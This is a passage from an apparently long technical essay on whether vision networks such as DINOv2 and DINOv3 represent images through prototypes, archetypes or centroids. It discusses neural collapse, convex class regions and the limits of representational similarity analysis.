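With three classes, the centroids form an equilateral triangle, and the cosine similarity between any two is −1/2. With *C* classes, the similarity is −1/(*C* − 1). For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this is about −0.001, so the centroids are almost at right angles to one another.

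Complete collapse would make a second centroid per class useless. All the giraffe images would share one point, so none could be more typical than another, and that point would be as far from the camel point as from the lorry point. The list of distances would identify the class and carry no other information. Edelman's Chorus of Prototypes therefore depends on collapse being incomplete, because only departures from collapse could preserve the similarities between classes and between images.

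Ordinary training can easily produce such departures, because collapse requires classes of equal size, consistent labels and training that continues well after errors reach zero. It also requires at least *C* − 1 dimensions for *C* classes, so the smallest DINOv3 model, with 384 output activations, couldn't place 1,000 centroids at equal distances from one another. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that standard training does not enforce collapse in practice. Training that explicitly pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images away can get closer to it.

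A comparison by Avidan and colleagues suggests that supervised classifiers come close to having one centre per class. They computed centroids and trained a linear readout on 90% of the data, then tested both on the rest. For the three vision models trained with class labels, the linear readout's advantage over the centroids ranged from −0.5 to 1.6 points. For the other twelve (eleven self-supervised and one trained on captions), it ranged from 2.8 to 10 points. Neural collapse would predict this difference. But two of the supervised models had learned from the dataset used for the test, and researchers disagree about whether collapse extends to new images. The comparison also doesn't show whether more centroids would close the gap for the other twelve.

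The second property appears to fail in trained ImageNet classifiers. If it and the third held exactly, the cosine similarity between final-layer weights would be the same for every pair of classes. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) treated each class's weights as its prototype and averaged the cosine distances between classes over ten classifiers. Related classes were close together, such as hens and other birds, or holsters and weapons. The averaging involved rescaling, so the result shows that the spacing is uneven, but not by how much.

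This uneven spacing was related to models' accuracy. Bersch and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from photographs of other classes and tested 35 models. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower when the two classes were far apart on their scale than when they were close. It didn't show the same steady decline when distance was measured in a dictionary-like hierarchy of word meanings. The arrangement of the class weights therefore captures something about visual confusion that the names of the classes do not. However, the experiment didn't test whether those distances caused the errors, because it didn't move any activation vectors.

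### Groups inside a collapsed class

Collapse is always relative to a set of labels. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) measures it for both broad ImageNet categories and the original 1,000. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023), Yang, Steinhardt and Hu trained models on broad labels and then looked for the narrower classes inside them.

In one experiment, researchers merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships. A ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, was then trained only on the five merged labels. By the usual measures, its representations collapsed as expected into five tight, evenly spaced clusters. But the average squared distance between the representations of two aeroplanes was smaller than that between an aeroplane and a dog. This difference remained after 1,000 passes through the training images.

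To see how much of the original classification remained, Yang and colleagues made a two-dimensional map of each merged class with t-SNE, a method that keeps close neighbours together. They split each map into two groups with k-means and trained a linear classifier to recognise the ten groups from the activations. The classifier identified the original classes of new images with more than 93% accuracy, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained with all ten labels.

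Yang and colleagues helped the procedure by telling the clustering method how many groups to find and by matching the groups to the original classes in whichever way gave the highest score. Someone who knew the merged label and guessed between its two classes would be right half the time, so the relevant baseline is 50% rather than 10%, but 93% is still far above that. t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between groups, but the final classifier used the activations themselves.

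The network's activations have two centres for the merged class, even though its output gives aeroplanes and dogs the same label and the task doesn't require it to tell them apart. So finding several centres in an ordinary network would not show that its decisions depend on them.

It is also an unusually favourable case, because aeroplanes and dogs look nothing alike. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 natural groups. Within one group of vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed. When the researchers merged classes at random instead, the separation was much clearer. Sitting and flying birds probably resemble each other more than aeroplanes and dogs do, so a network may not keep them apart.

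In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues split every CIFAR-10 class at random into two halves and trained a network on the resulting 20 labels. The activations first formed ten clusters, following the real classes, and only later moved towards 20. The relationship between the two halves of each class was still visible at the end. Evidently, both the labels and the appearance of the images shape the activations, and appearance does so earlier. The fine structure appeared in the ResNet and DenseNet families of networks but not in VGG, and its strength depended on the training settings.

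### Variation towards rival classes

Large pretrained models are much less collapsed than these small classifiers. Avidan and colleagues standardized every activation, which puts the origin at the average image, and then measured a radius *R* for each class. *R* is the typical distance of the class's images from their centroid, divided by the centroid's distance from the origin. In DINOv3 7B, *R* ranged from 0.4 to 4.3 across the ImageNet classes and averaged 1.5, so on average images were further from their class's centroid than the centroid was from the average image. Comparing each image with one centroid per class still gave the right class 85.5% of the time.

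This is possible because the space has 4,096 dimensions. If a class's variation were spread evenly over them, only 1/4,096 of its variance would lie along any one direction, and very little would point towards another class. Avidan and colleagues calculated that accuracy would then stay near 100% until *R* reached about 20. Measured accuracy fell steeply within the much smaller range of *R* they observed. It also varied widely between classes with almost the same radius, from 61.8% to 99.6% among the 89 classes with *R* between 1.2 and 1.3. The direction of the variation must therefore matter as well as its size.

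To test this, they subtracted each class's centroid from its images, applied a random rotation to the differences, and added the centroid back. This preserves every image's distance from its centroid and from the other images of its class, and changes only how the variation within the class lines up with the centroids. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%, and reached at least 99.9% in the other models with listed results. A further rotation of each whole class, which also changed the angles between the centroids, made almost no difference.

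Part of this result follows from how the classifier works. Its scores are dot products with the centroids, so only variation along the centroids' directions can change them, and a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions moves nearly all the variation away from those directions. The more informative finding is that, before the rotation, images within a class differed disproportionately in how much they resembled the class's strongest rival, as leopard images do with jaguars. On average, the direction of that rival's centroid accounted for about 1.4% of the class's variance, roughly 60 times an even share across all dimensions.

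They differ even more in how strongly they resemble leopards. Avidan and colleagues showed this by enlarging the variation around each class's centroid until the centroid itself contributed almost nothing. Accuracy fell to 39.2%, compared with 0.1%, or chance, after a random rotation. Differences from a centroid average to zero, so around half of them should point away from it, and 39.2% is therefore close to the most we could expect. In 93% of classes, the variation was larger along the class's own centroid than along any other. Those classes averaged 87.4% accuracy, compared with 60.1% for the rest. The effect was weaker in CLIP, where accuracy with enlarged variation fell to 7.7%.

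A simple explanation is that a clear photograph of a leopard produces the same pattern of activations as an unclear one, but more strongly. This would spread the class's representations out along the direction of its centroid without any comparison to a stored leopard prototype.

Classes compete with few rivals at a time. When DINOv3 7B's classifier was limited to the correct class and its six strongest rivals, its accuracy was within 3 points of its accuracy with all 1,000 classes. Twelve rivals brought it within 2 points, and 37 within 1. Across the study's 36 models, which included audio and language models, the median number of rivals needed to come within 3 points was 20. Avidan and colleagues recorded which wrong class scored highest for each image. For a typical class, this was the same rival in more than half of the images, and one of about 14 rivals in 90% of them.

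Most of the rivals make sense visually. For leopards they include snow leopards, jaguars and cheetahs, and for oranges they include lemons and bananas. Others come from the scenes in which an object appears, such as plates for king crabs, stages for flutes and grocery stores for oranges, so the activations record context as well as shape.

Choosing rival classes by the direction of a class's variation worked better than choosing those with the most similar centroids. The median model needed 54 rivals to come within 1 point of full accuracy with the first method and 87 with the second. Distances between centroids therefore only partly show which categories a model confuses.

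### Predicting the accuracy of each class

Avidan and colleagues turned these measurements into a formula for each class's accuracy. For an image of class *k*, they divide all the scores by the length of the class's centroid. The score for the correct class is then

1 + Rσₖsₖ,

and the score for a rival *r* is

gᵣ + Rσᵣsᵣ.

Here gᵣ is the cosine similarity between the two centroids, and σₖ and σᵣ are the shares of the class's spread along each of them. The numbers sₖ and sᵣ describe the individual image and have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The classifier is right when the first score exceeds every rival's score.

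For DINOv3 7B, the averages are roughly R = 1.5, σₖ = 0.24, σᵣ = 0.12 and gᵣ = 0.29. The correct score then averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the strongest rival's score averages 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.18. When the correct score is average, the rival's score would have to be almost four standard deviations above its own average to exceed it. When the correct score is two standard deviations below average, at 0.28, the rival's score is higher about half the time. Most errors should therefore occur on images that are poor examples of their own class.

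The full formula treats the scores as following bell curves. It takes each possible value *z* of sₖ, finds the probability that each rival scores lower, multiplies these probabilities together, and averages the result over all values of *z*:

accuracy = average over *z* of ∏ᵣ Φ( [(σₖ − ρᵣσᵣ)z + (1 − gᵣ)/R] / [σᵣ√(1 − ρᵣ²)] ).

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and ρᵣ is the correlation between sₖ and sᵣ. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the rivals' scores vary independently once the correct class's score is fixed. Avidan and colleagues used the 20 strongest rivals of each class.

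On its own, the formula overestimates accuracy because real scores have more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. It predicts an average accuracy of 87.6% for the vision models, but the actual average is 81.2%. Avidan and colleagues corrected this by multiplying *R* by one number per model (1.316 for DINOv3 7B), chosen to fit the observed accuracies. Across the 36 models, this number correlated at 0.90 with a separate measure of how common extreme values were, so the correction isn't arbitrary. With it, predicted and actual accuracies for the 1,000 classes correlated at 0.95, with a typical error of about 4 points. The correlation was above 0.93 for every model.

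The formula also helps explain why larger models do better. Centroid accuracy rose from 70.6% in the smallest DINOv3 transformer to 85.5% in the largest. The largest matched the second largest in accuracy even though its classes were more widely spread. More of its variation lay along the correct centroid, where the spread was twice that along the strongest rival centroid. In the smallest model, the two spreads were about equal.

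The formula uses the averages, spreads and correlations of the centroid scores to calculate how often the correct score is highest. Its results correlate with the accuracies at 0.95, which is impressive for so compact a description, but the prediction is not fully independent because the accuracies come from the same scores. The good fit shows that a few statistics summarize the scores well and that most of the 1,000 centroids can be ignored for any one class, but not that the network itself is organised around those centroids.

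### Scores, centroids and distances

The scores are weighted sums, which keep rising as an activation vector moves past the centroid. They therefore don't support the strongest interpretation of these results, that DINOv3 represents each image by its distances to a small set of prototypes. A plain linear code would produce the same scores and the same formula.

Building the classifier from centroids also guaranteed that centroids would be the relevant directions. Avidan and colleagues compared centroids with a trained linear readout, which was 3 points more accurate for DINOv3 7B. The two methods' per-class accuracies had a correlation of 0.84, so mostly the same classes were difficult for both. But the rotation and the analysis of rivals used only the centroids. Repeating the analysis with the linear readout's directions might reveal equally few rivals, and would show whether centroids have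 any special role.

The centroids also don't account for most of the geometry. In a simulation meant to resemble DINOv3 7B, Avidan and colleagues gave each class variation along the directions of its own centroid and 20 rival centroids. With the values they chose, those directions contain only about an eighth of the variance, if we treat them as orthogonal. The rest has little effect on which centroid an image is matched to, but it could still encode pose, lighting, parts or other differences between two leopards. A few prototypes can therefore predict a class's accuracy without fully describing its images.

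The rotation is a causal test of the centroid classifier but not of the network, because it altered stored activation vectors from the last layer, and the released DINOv3 model has no later layers for the change to affect. It also used a different rotation for each class, which requires knowing each image's class in advance. A more direct test would rotate the variation in a middle layer of an ImageNet classifier and run the remaining layers. If those layers depend mainly on the centroid directions, rotating only the variation outside those directions should barely change the output, while an equally large change along them should alter it.

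## Do vision transformers build their representations from mixtures of prototypes?

Category centroids describe whole images and explain only part of DINOv3's geometry. A vision transformer also produces an activation vector for each patch of an image, and that vector may have to carry colour, texture and position as well as category. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed that DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, builds these vectors by mixing reference points. The vector for a patch showing a rabbit would combine a position among animals (rabbit), one among colours (brown) and one among textures (fluffy). The paper calls this idea the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, a way of adding shapes together.

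The reference points are archetypes, which are extreme cases rather than typical ones. The hypothesis therefore differs from Edelman's, although both describe an item by its relation to a set of reference points.

### Adding up weighted averages

The convex hull of a set of points is the shape formed by all their weighted averages with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Two points give the line segment between them, and three points give a triangle.

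Fel and colleagues divide the archetypes **a**₁, **a**₂, … into groups T₁, T₂, …, which they call tiles. A patch's activation vector is then

**x** = Σ_{i in S} Σ_{j in Tᵢ} zⱼ**a**ⱼ,

where the weights zⱼ are at least 0 and add up to 1 within each group. *S* is the set of groups that are active for this patch, and it contains only a few of them. In words, each active group contributes one weighted average of its own archetypes, and the vector is the sum of these contributions.

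Suppose the animal group has a fox at (0, 0) and a rabbit at (4, 0), and the colour group has white at (0, 0) and brown at (0, 6). A brown rabbit is at (4, 0) + (0, 6) = (4, 6). A light brown animal halfway between a fox and a rabbit is at (2, 3). Each group's hull is a line segment, and adding every point of one segment to every point of the other produces a rectangle, the Minkowski sum of the two segments.

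The usual alternative is the linear representation hypothesis, in which **x** is a sum of a few features, each with its own direction and strength. There are many more directions than dimensions, and they are nearly at right angles to one another. A feature's strength has no upper limit, so a vector can always become more rabbit-like. Under the Minkowski hypothesis, the weights in a group add up to a fixed total, so a vector can become more rabbit-like only by becoming less fox-like, and it cannot go past the rabbit archetype.

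This difference matters only if the archetypes are constrained. The layer that Fel and colleagues studied has 768 activations per patch, so a single group of 769 archetypes, placed far enough out, could fit any data because its convex hull would contain every vector the layer produces. The hypothesis becomes testable if the archetypes must be few or must lie close to real activation vectors.

### Conceptual spaces

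The idea of groups comes partly from the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. In *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning*, he explains that the theory of conceptual spaces sorts information into domains, such as colour, shape and force, each with its own geometry. In this theory, natural concepts occupy convex regions of these domains. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so if two shades are red, every shade between them is red too.

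Convex regions are closely related to prototypes. Christian Balkenius and Gärdenfors point out in *Spaces in the Brain* that some positions in a convex region are more central than others, which would explain why some members of a category seem more typical. Prototypes also produce convex regions, because the boundaries between them are flat and each prototype's region lies on one side of each of its boundaries.

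But an ordinary linear classifier also has convex regions, for the same reason, even if it has no prototypes. A category with several prototypes can have a region that isn't convex. Finding convex regions would therefore be evidence against some arrangements with several prototypes per category, but would not distinguish one prototype per category from a linear code.

The Minkowski hypothesis treats its groups as domains and its archetypes as prototypes, though archetypes are only loosely comparable to prototypes. A robin is a typical bird and would lie near the middle of the bird region, while the archetypes would lie at its corners, perhaps a penguin, an ostrich and a hummingbird. The robin would therefore be a mixture of less typical birds.

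### Are class regions convex?

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, measured convexity in two ways. For the Euclidean score, they took two items that the model assigned to the same class and placed ten evenly spaced points on the line between their activation vectors. They ran the rest of the network from each point and counted how many it assigned to that class. Unlike most geometric measures, this score shows how the later layers respond to altered activations.

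For the graph score, they connected each vector to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest route between two members of a class. The score is the share of intermediate vectors on that route that belong to the class. Unlike the Euclidean score, it allows for regions that follow a curve.

They tested models of images, speech, text, body movement and blood cells, before and after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples). Scores were far above chance in all of them. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, random labels gave a graph score of 0.13%. Fine-tuning generally raised the scores. For example, the graph score in the last layer of the blood-cell model rose from 78.4% to 98.9%.

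A linear classifier assigns the classes from the last layer, so the Euclidean score there is always 100% and only the earlier layers can provide evidence. In the movement model, the score was already about 80% in the first layer measured, although that model had only four classes.

Tětková and colleagues also found that the more convex a class was before fine-tuning, the larger the share of its members the model tended to recognise afterwards. The correlations were 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean score. The paper describes this association as strong. I would call it weak, though clear, because convexity accounted for only about 5% or 6% of the variation between classes.

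Convexity also depends on how the model was trained. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2024) computed graph scores for 27 broad categories of everyday objects in six vision transformers. In the last layer, two models trained with class labels scored 57% and 59%. Two versions of BEiT, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images, scored about 20%, and two versions of data2vec, which learned in a similar way, scored 40% and 58%. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, all six scored between 65% and 73%. So using a transformer does not guarantee convex regions, and training with labels contributes substantially to them.

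### The argument from attention

Fel and colleagues' main theoretical argument is that attention, the operation by which patches exchange information in a transformer, already computes sums of weighted averages. Each attention layer has several heads. A head computes three lists of numbers from each patch's vector: a query, a key and a value. To update a patch, it compares that patch's query **q** with every patch's key **k**ⱼ and turns the results into weights:

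αⱼ = exp(**q** · **k**ⱼ) / Σₗ exp(**q** · **k**ₗ).

The formula leaves out a constant that scales the products. The head's output is Σⱼ αⱼ**v**ⱼ, where **v**ⱼ is the value of patch *j*. Because the weights αⱼ are positive and add up to 1, the output always lies in the convex hull of the values.

Suppose a head has two values, (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the products are 0 and 1.1. The weights are then 0.25 and 0.75, and the output is (3, 0). If another head averages (0, 0) and (0, 6) equally, its output is (0, 3). The layer adds the outputs to get (3, 3), which lies inside the rectangle from the earlier example. Before adding the outputs, the layer multiplies each one by a matrix, which moves the corners of the hull but doesn't change the weights.

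This proves that the output of an attention step lies in a Minkowski sum, but not that the outputs fill that sum. Fel and colleagues show that the outputs would fill it if every head could produce any set of weights. A head in DINOv2-B, the version they studied, can't do this because it weights 261 vectors (256 patches, the class token and four extra tokens called registers) using a query of only 64 numbers.

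A larger gap is that the hypothesis requires a fixed set of archetypes, such as one rabbit corner for all images, while the corners in attention change with every image. The values come from the patches of the current image, so a photograph of a rabbit and a photograph of a lorry have different hulls. Attention is more like an exemplar model, since it weights items by how well they match a query, but the items are other parts of the same image instead of remembered examples.

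Attention is also only one step in each layer. The network adds attention's output to the patch's existing vector and passes the sum through a nonlinear feedforward network, which need not preserve weighted averages. It also rescales the vectors. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling can break the argument, but suggest that many such operations become harmless once their settings are fixed after training. That is true of batch normalization, but DINOv2 uses layer normalization, which calculates a new scale for every vector.

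Researchers can directly test whether a vector lies in a convex hull. *MANAR* (2026) added a memory to the attention layers of pretrained transformers and checked whether the outputs were still weighted averages of the input's values. Often more than half of them were not. Running the same check with a limited set of archetypes shared by all images, instead of each input's values, would test the hypothesis's claim, which attention alone does not guarantee.

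### What the 32,000 features show

Fel and colleagues began their study of DINOv2 with the linear account. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few directions in a learned dictionary. The dictionary had 32,000 directions, and each vector could use eight. After training on 1.4 million ImageNet images, the autoencoder reproduced more than 88% of the variation in the activations, so the linear account describes this layer fairly well.

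Several findings didn't fit the simplest version of that account. The directions were more similar to one another than random directions would be, and much more similar than directions chosen to be spread out. Some pairs, such as those for white and black shirts, were nearly opposite. Three features, which indicated the left, right and bottom of the image, were active across the whole dataset, although features should rarely be active.

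Part of this may come from the method. To make the dictionary more stable, Fel and colleagues required each entry to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, so the entries will be unevenly spread if those vectors are. The random directions used for comparison did not have this restriction. Fel and colleagues also suggest that an autoencoder would place more entries wherever the activations vary most.

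They also found that the features most useful for a task, such as estimating depth, resembled one another more than randomly chosen features did. But they chose these features partly by how well their directions matched the weights of a linear readout for the task, and directions that match the same weights tend to resemble one another.

Fel and colleagues also found evidence that didn't depend on the dictionary by analysing the patches of a single image. A few principal components captured most of the variation among the patches' vectors. Plotted as colours, these components changed smoothly within objects and often changed at their edges. The pattern remained after the information about each patch's position was removed, so position alone can't explain it. This suggests that the vectors vary continuously, but neighbouring patches of a photograph usually look alike, and many kinds of code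 would preserve that similarity.

Patch position is an example of how hard it is to tell the accounts apart. In the early layers, a linear readout could identify a patch's exact place in the grid. By the last layers, the position information had shrunk to a two-dimensional sheet. If the sheet is roughly rectangular, we can describe a patch's position equally well as a mixture of four corner archetypes or with two linear features, one for horizontal position and one for vertical.

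### The direct tests

Fel and colleagues then tested the hypothesis in three ways on the last layer of DINOv2-B.

They drew straight lines between patch vectors and measured how far the points on each line were from the nearest real vector. The lines quickly moved away from the data, while routes that stepped from neighbour to neighbour stayed close by construction, since they pass through real vectors. Fel and colleagues count this as support for the hypothesis because the routes could follow the faces of the hulls. But a Minkowski sum of convex hulls is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The result is compatible with the hypothesis if real vectors occupy only part of the sum, or if different patches use different groups, but neither possibility makes it evidence for the hypothesis.

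The strongest result comes from archetypal analysis, which rebuilds each vector as a weighted average of a few archetypes that are themselves averages of real vectors. Despite these restrictions, it had a lower error than the sparse autoencoder with only ten archetypes per image. Fel and colleagues note that a random point in a high-dimensional space would almost never lie in the convex hull of so few others.

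However, the comparison is uneven because archetypal analysis fits ten new archetypes to each image, while the autoencoder uses one dictionary for all images. Ten archetypes also span at most nine dimensions, so principal component analysis, which finds the best-fitting nine-dimensional flat space, must do at least as well. The low error may therefore show only that each image's vectors lie close to a low-dimensional space. A better measure of the hypothesis would be how much the error increases when approximations must stay inside the archetypes' convex hull instead of using the whole nine-dimensional space. The test also used a single group of archetypes, so it provides no evidence that vectors are sums of several mixtures.

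Finally, Fel and colleagues looked at which archetypes tended to be active together. After they sorted the archetypes by cluster, the table of joint activity had bright blocks along its diagonal, as separate groups would produce. The sparse autoencoder's features showed no such blocks. Sorting can bring out blocks in any table with some correlations, so we would need to see how strong the blocks are in shuffled data.

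Fel and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say that other geometries could also produce it. They studied one model and didn't test whether the proposed groups have causal effects. They present their hypothesis as a refinement of the linear account, not a refutation. They suggest checking whether each attention head has its own block of archetypes, which would be a more specific test than any of the three.

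Chen, Ahn and Tsao (2026), in *Prototypes of the Mind*, trained a network to re-express each of DINOv3's patch vectors as a weighted average of up to 128 prototypes, drawn from a learned set of 1,000. They then used the weights to predict activity in eight regions of the human visual cortex. The average correlation with the recorded activity was 0.394, compared with 0.338 when they used DINOv3's features directly. The new network added four attention layers, which may account for some of the improvement. It could also produce only mixtures, so its success doesn't show that DINOv3's own vectors are mixtures of prototypes.

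### Attention, training or the images themselves?

DINOv2's training is another reason to expect prototypes. Like the original DINO, it learns to match different views of an image to the same prototypes. An extra network, called a head, reduces the output for each view to 256 numbers and scores it against about 128,000 prototypes. The scores are converted to probabilities, and training adjusts one copy of the network, the student, so that its probabilities match those of another copy, the teacher. A separate head with another 128,000 prototypes does the same for individual patches that are hidden from the student.

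Fel and colleagues argue that this encourages the network to represent each patch as a mixture of prototypes. The objective doesn't require that, because no step uses the probabilities to average the prototypes. The prototypes are also in the head's 256-dimensional space, whereas Fel and colleagues looked for archetypes among the 768 activations. The head computes a long list of similarities to prototypes, which is closer to Edelman's distance code than to a mixture. But this list is part of the training procedure, and the activations need only contain enough information for the head to produce it.

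If the objective creates the structure, other vision models may lack it. If attention creates it, we would expect to find it even in a transformer with random weights, since that also computes weighted averages. The table shows where each explanation predicts the structure should appear.

| Source of the structure | Untrained transformer | Transformer trained without prototypes | Network without attention, trained with prototypes |
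|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Present | Present | Absent |
| Training against prototypes | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Smooth variation within natural images | Present | Present | Present |

More than one explanation could be true, so the strength of the structure would matter as well as its presence. Running archetypal analysis on an untrained DINOv2 would be an easy first step.

### Mixture weights are not distances

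Even if the hypothesis is correct, DINOv2 may not use a distance code. In the rectangle example, the brown rabbit at (4, 6) has a rabbit weight of 1 but is 6 units from the rabbit archetype at (4, 0). A white animal halfway between a fox and a rabbit, at (2, 0), has a rabbit weight of only 0.5 but is 2 units from that archetype. Distance in the whole space depends on both the animal and its colour. To recover how rabbit-like each one is, we would have to separate the animal group's contribution and measure the distance within that group.

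The weights can also be linear functions of the vector. In this example, a vector's rabbit weight is its first coordinate divided by 4, so a linear probe can read it out exactly. More generally, if a group's archetypes are the corners of a triangle, or of the equivalent shape in more dimensions, each weight is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the group's contribution, plus a constant. The hypothesis then amounts to a linear code with limits on each feature's value. Archetypes help organise the geometry, but they don't play the role that distances play in the Chorus of Prototypes.

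### Steering towards an archetype

The limits matter for steering, which means changing a model's activations to change its output. Under the linear account, adding a larger multiple of a feature's direction produces a stronger effect. Adding (4, 0) would turn a brown fox at (0, 6) into a brown rabbit. Adding twice as much would give (8, 6), which is outside the rectangle and unlike any vector the layer normally produces.

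Under the Minkowski hypothesis, steering should move the vector towards an archetype and stop when it gets there. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why steering often stops helping, or becomes harmful, when researchers move the vector too far. They didn't test this explanation by steering DINOv2, and a linear account can also explain the pattern if later layers work well only within the range of activations they encountered in training. As with overshooting a prototype, it would be more informative to measure where the effect peaks. The Minkowski hypothesis predicts a peak at an archetype estimated beforehand from other images.

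If we moved the brown fox all the way to the rabbit archetype at (4, 0), we would get a white rabbit, because the colour group's contribution would disappear. To get a brown rabbit instead, we have to replace only the animal group's contribution, which requires knowing what the groups are.

Activations alone generally can't reveal which groups of prototypes a network mixes. The same rectangle is the sum of a horizontal segment of length 4 and a vertical one of length 6, or of two horizontal segments of lengths 1 and 3 and the same vertical one. Fel and colleagues prove that such decompositions are generally not unique, and that even simple shapes can have infinitely many. They propose finding the groups from the attention weights and the activations of earlier layers, which show which averages the network actually computed. Researchers could then steer one head's average without changing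 the others, and check whether the animal changes but its colour does not.

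## What can representational similarity analysis establish?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) examines the distances between a network's activation vectors, whereas archetypal analysis tests whether a few reference points can rebuild those vectors. If a network represented images by their distances to several prototypes, those distances would predict which pairs of images have similar activations, and we can use RSA to check that prediction. A match wouldn't show that the network uses the prototypes, because RSA measures activations without changing them.

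### From a set of images to a correlation

A researcher chooses a set of images and records the activation vector that one layer produces for each. The distances between all pairs of vectors form a table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). For 120 images, it contains 7,140 distances, one for each pair.

Each hypothesis needs its own representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). For a distance code, the researcher picks the prototypes, lists each image's distances to them, and uses the distance between two images' lists as the entry for that pair. For the hypothesis that only category labels matter, the entry is 0 if the two images share a label and 1 if they don't. If the prototype distances come from the layer under test, the researcher also needs a control RDM built from distances to the same number of random points.

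The researcher then correlates the network's RDM with each hypothesis's RDM. A rank correlation compares only the order of the distances, so it suits theories that predict which pairs are closer but not by how much. Spearman's rank correlation, the usual choice, favours hypotheses that predict many ties, as the label hypothesis does. A version that averages over random tie-breaking is fairer.

The 7,140 distances aren't independent, since each image contributes to 119 of them. The researcher therefore estimates the uncertainty in the correlation by repeatedly resampling the images, allowing repeats, and recalculating the correlation each time.

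Interpreting the result also requires a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that a correct hypothesis could reach with noisy data. For human judgements, one estimate is how well each person's RDM correlates with the average of the others. If that correlation is 0.6, a hypothesis that scores 0.55 is nearly as good as possible. A frozen network normally gives the same activations every time, so its ceiling for a fixed set of images is 1, and a score of 0.55 leaves much of its geometry unexplained.

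RSA measures more of the geometry than a probe does. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that a linear decoder shows a single projection of the geometry, while the full set of distances captures what any linear projection could reveal, provided the noise is equal in all directions. But the distances also include variation that later layers may not use. In Avidan and colleagues' simulation of DINOv3, the centroid directions that mattered for a class held only about an eighth of its variance. The remaining variance would strongly affect an RDM.

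### Telling the two meanings of "multiple prototypes" apart

Suppose category A has prototypes at 0 and 10 on a line, and category B has one at 5. The test images are two members of A, at 1 and 9, and one member of B, at 5.

A code that keeps the distances to all three prototypes represents the A members as (1, 4, 9) and (9, 4, 1), and the B member as (5, 0, 5). The A members are √128 ≈ 11.3 apart, and each is √48 ≈ 6.9 from the B member. A code that keeps only the distance to the nearest prototype of each category represents both A members as (1, 4) and the B member as (5, 0). The A members are now in the same place, √32 ≈ 5.7 from the B member. The table also gives the predictions of two simpler accounts.

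| Pair of images | Distances to all prototypes | Distance to each category's nearest prototype | Position on the line | Category labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 (both A) | 11.3 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 and 5 (A and B) | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 and 5 (A and B) | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4 | 1 |

RSA can distinguish the two prototype codes if the images include members of one category that lie on either side of another, because the codes then predict opposite orders of distances. If the categories are compact and well separated, both codes predict short distances within categories and long ones between them.

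These three images can't separate the distance code from plain position on the line, which involves no prototypes, because both predict the same order. Equally spaced pairs of images can separate them. Position predicts a distance of 2 between images at 2 and 4, and also between images at 4 and 6. The distance code predicts 3.5 for the first pair but only 2.8 for the second, because the images at 4 and 6 lie on opposite sides of B's prototype and equally far from it. Similarly, another A member at 2 would separate the nearest-prototype code from the labels. Its list, (2, 3), is 1.4 from the lists of the other two A members, whereas the labels predict no difference.

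Yang and colleagues' merged classes are a similar case with real photographs. By appearance, aeroplanes should be closer to ships than to dogs, but the training labels grouped aeroplanes with dogs. The activations clustered by label, so the labels evidently influenced the overall arrangement more than appearance did.

### Different codes with the same RDM

Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, explain that an RDM stays the same if we reorder the units or rotate the activation vectors. Suppose three units each measure an image's distance to one prototype. Rotating their responses would give three new units, each a weighted sum of the original three. The new units would no longer measure distances to prototypes, but the distances between images would be unchanged. RSA therefore can't determine whether individual units measure distance to an exemplar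 or position along an axis, which is the question Chang and Tsao answered for face cells.

Conversely, two codes can carry the same information but have different RDMs. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example in which four units encode a direction, such as the way an arrow points. Their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Each unit responds most strongly to its preferred direction and not at all to directions 90 degrees or more away. The test arrows point right, up, left and down.

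If the preferred directions coincide with the test arrows, each arrow activates one unit, and the responses to any two arrows are 1.41 apart. If all four preferred directions turn by 45 degrees, each arrow activates two units at 0.71 each. Neighbouring arrows then share one active unit, so their responses are 1 apart, while the responses to opposite arrows are still 1.41 apart. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly in both cases.

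These units resemble Edelman's modules, since each responds most to one reference value. So two networks could both use a distance code and still have different RDMs because their prototypes differ. A poor match between RDMs is stronger evidence against a particular set of prototypes than against distance codes in general.

Kriegeskorte and Wei show that the width of each unit's tuning matters too. A cat module that responds only to close matches will give almost no response to either a horse or a lorry, so its response barely distinguishes them. A hypothesis RDM for the Chorus of Prototypes therefore depends on how quickly the modules' responses fall off, as well as on which prototypes they represent.

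Even a good match may not favour one kind of network over another. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine network architectures with the human inferotemporal (IT) cortex, using images of 62 objects. After training and fitting to the brain data, all nine predicted IT's representational geometry well. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, Grujičić argues more generally that RSA is not enough to determine the mechanism.

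### A match produced by one pixel

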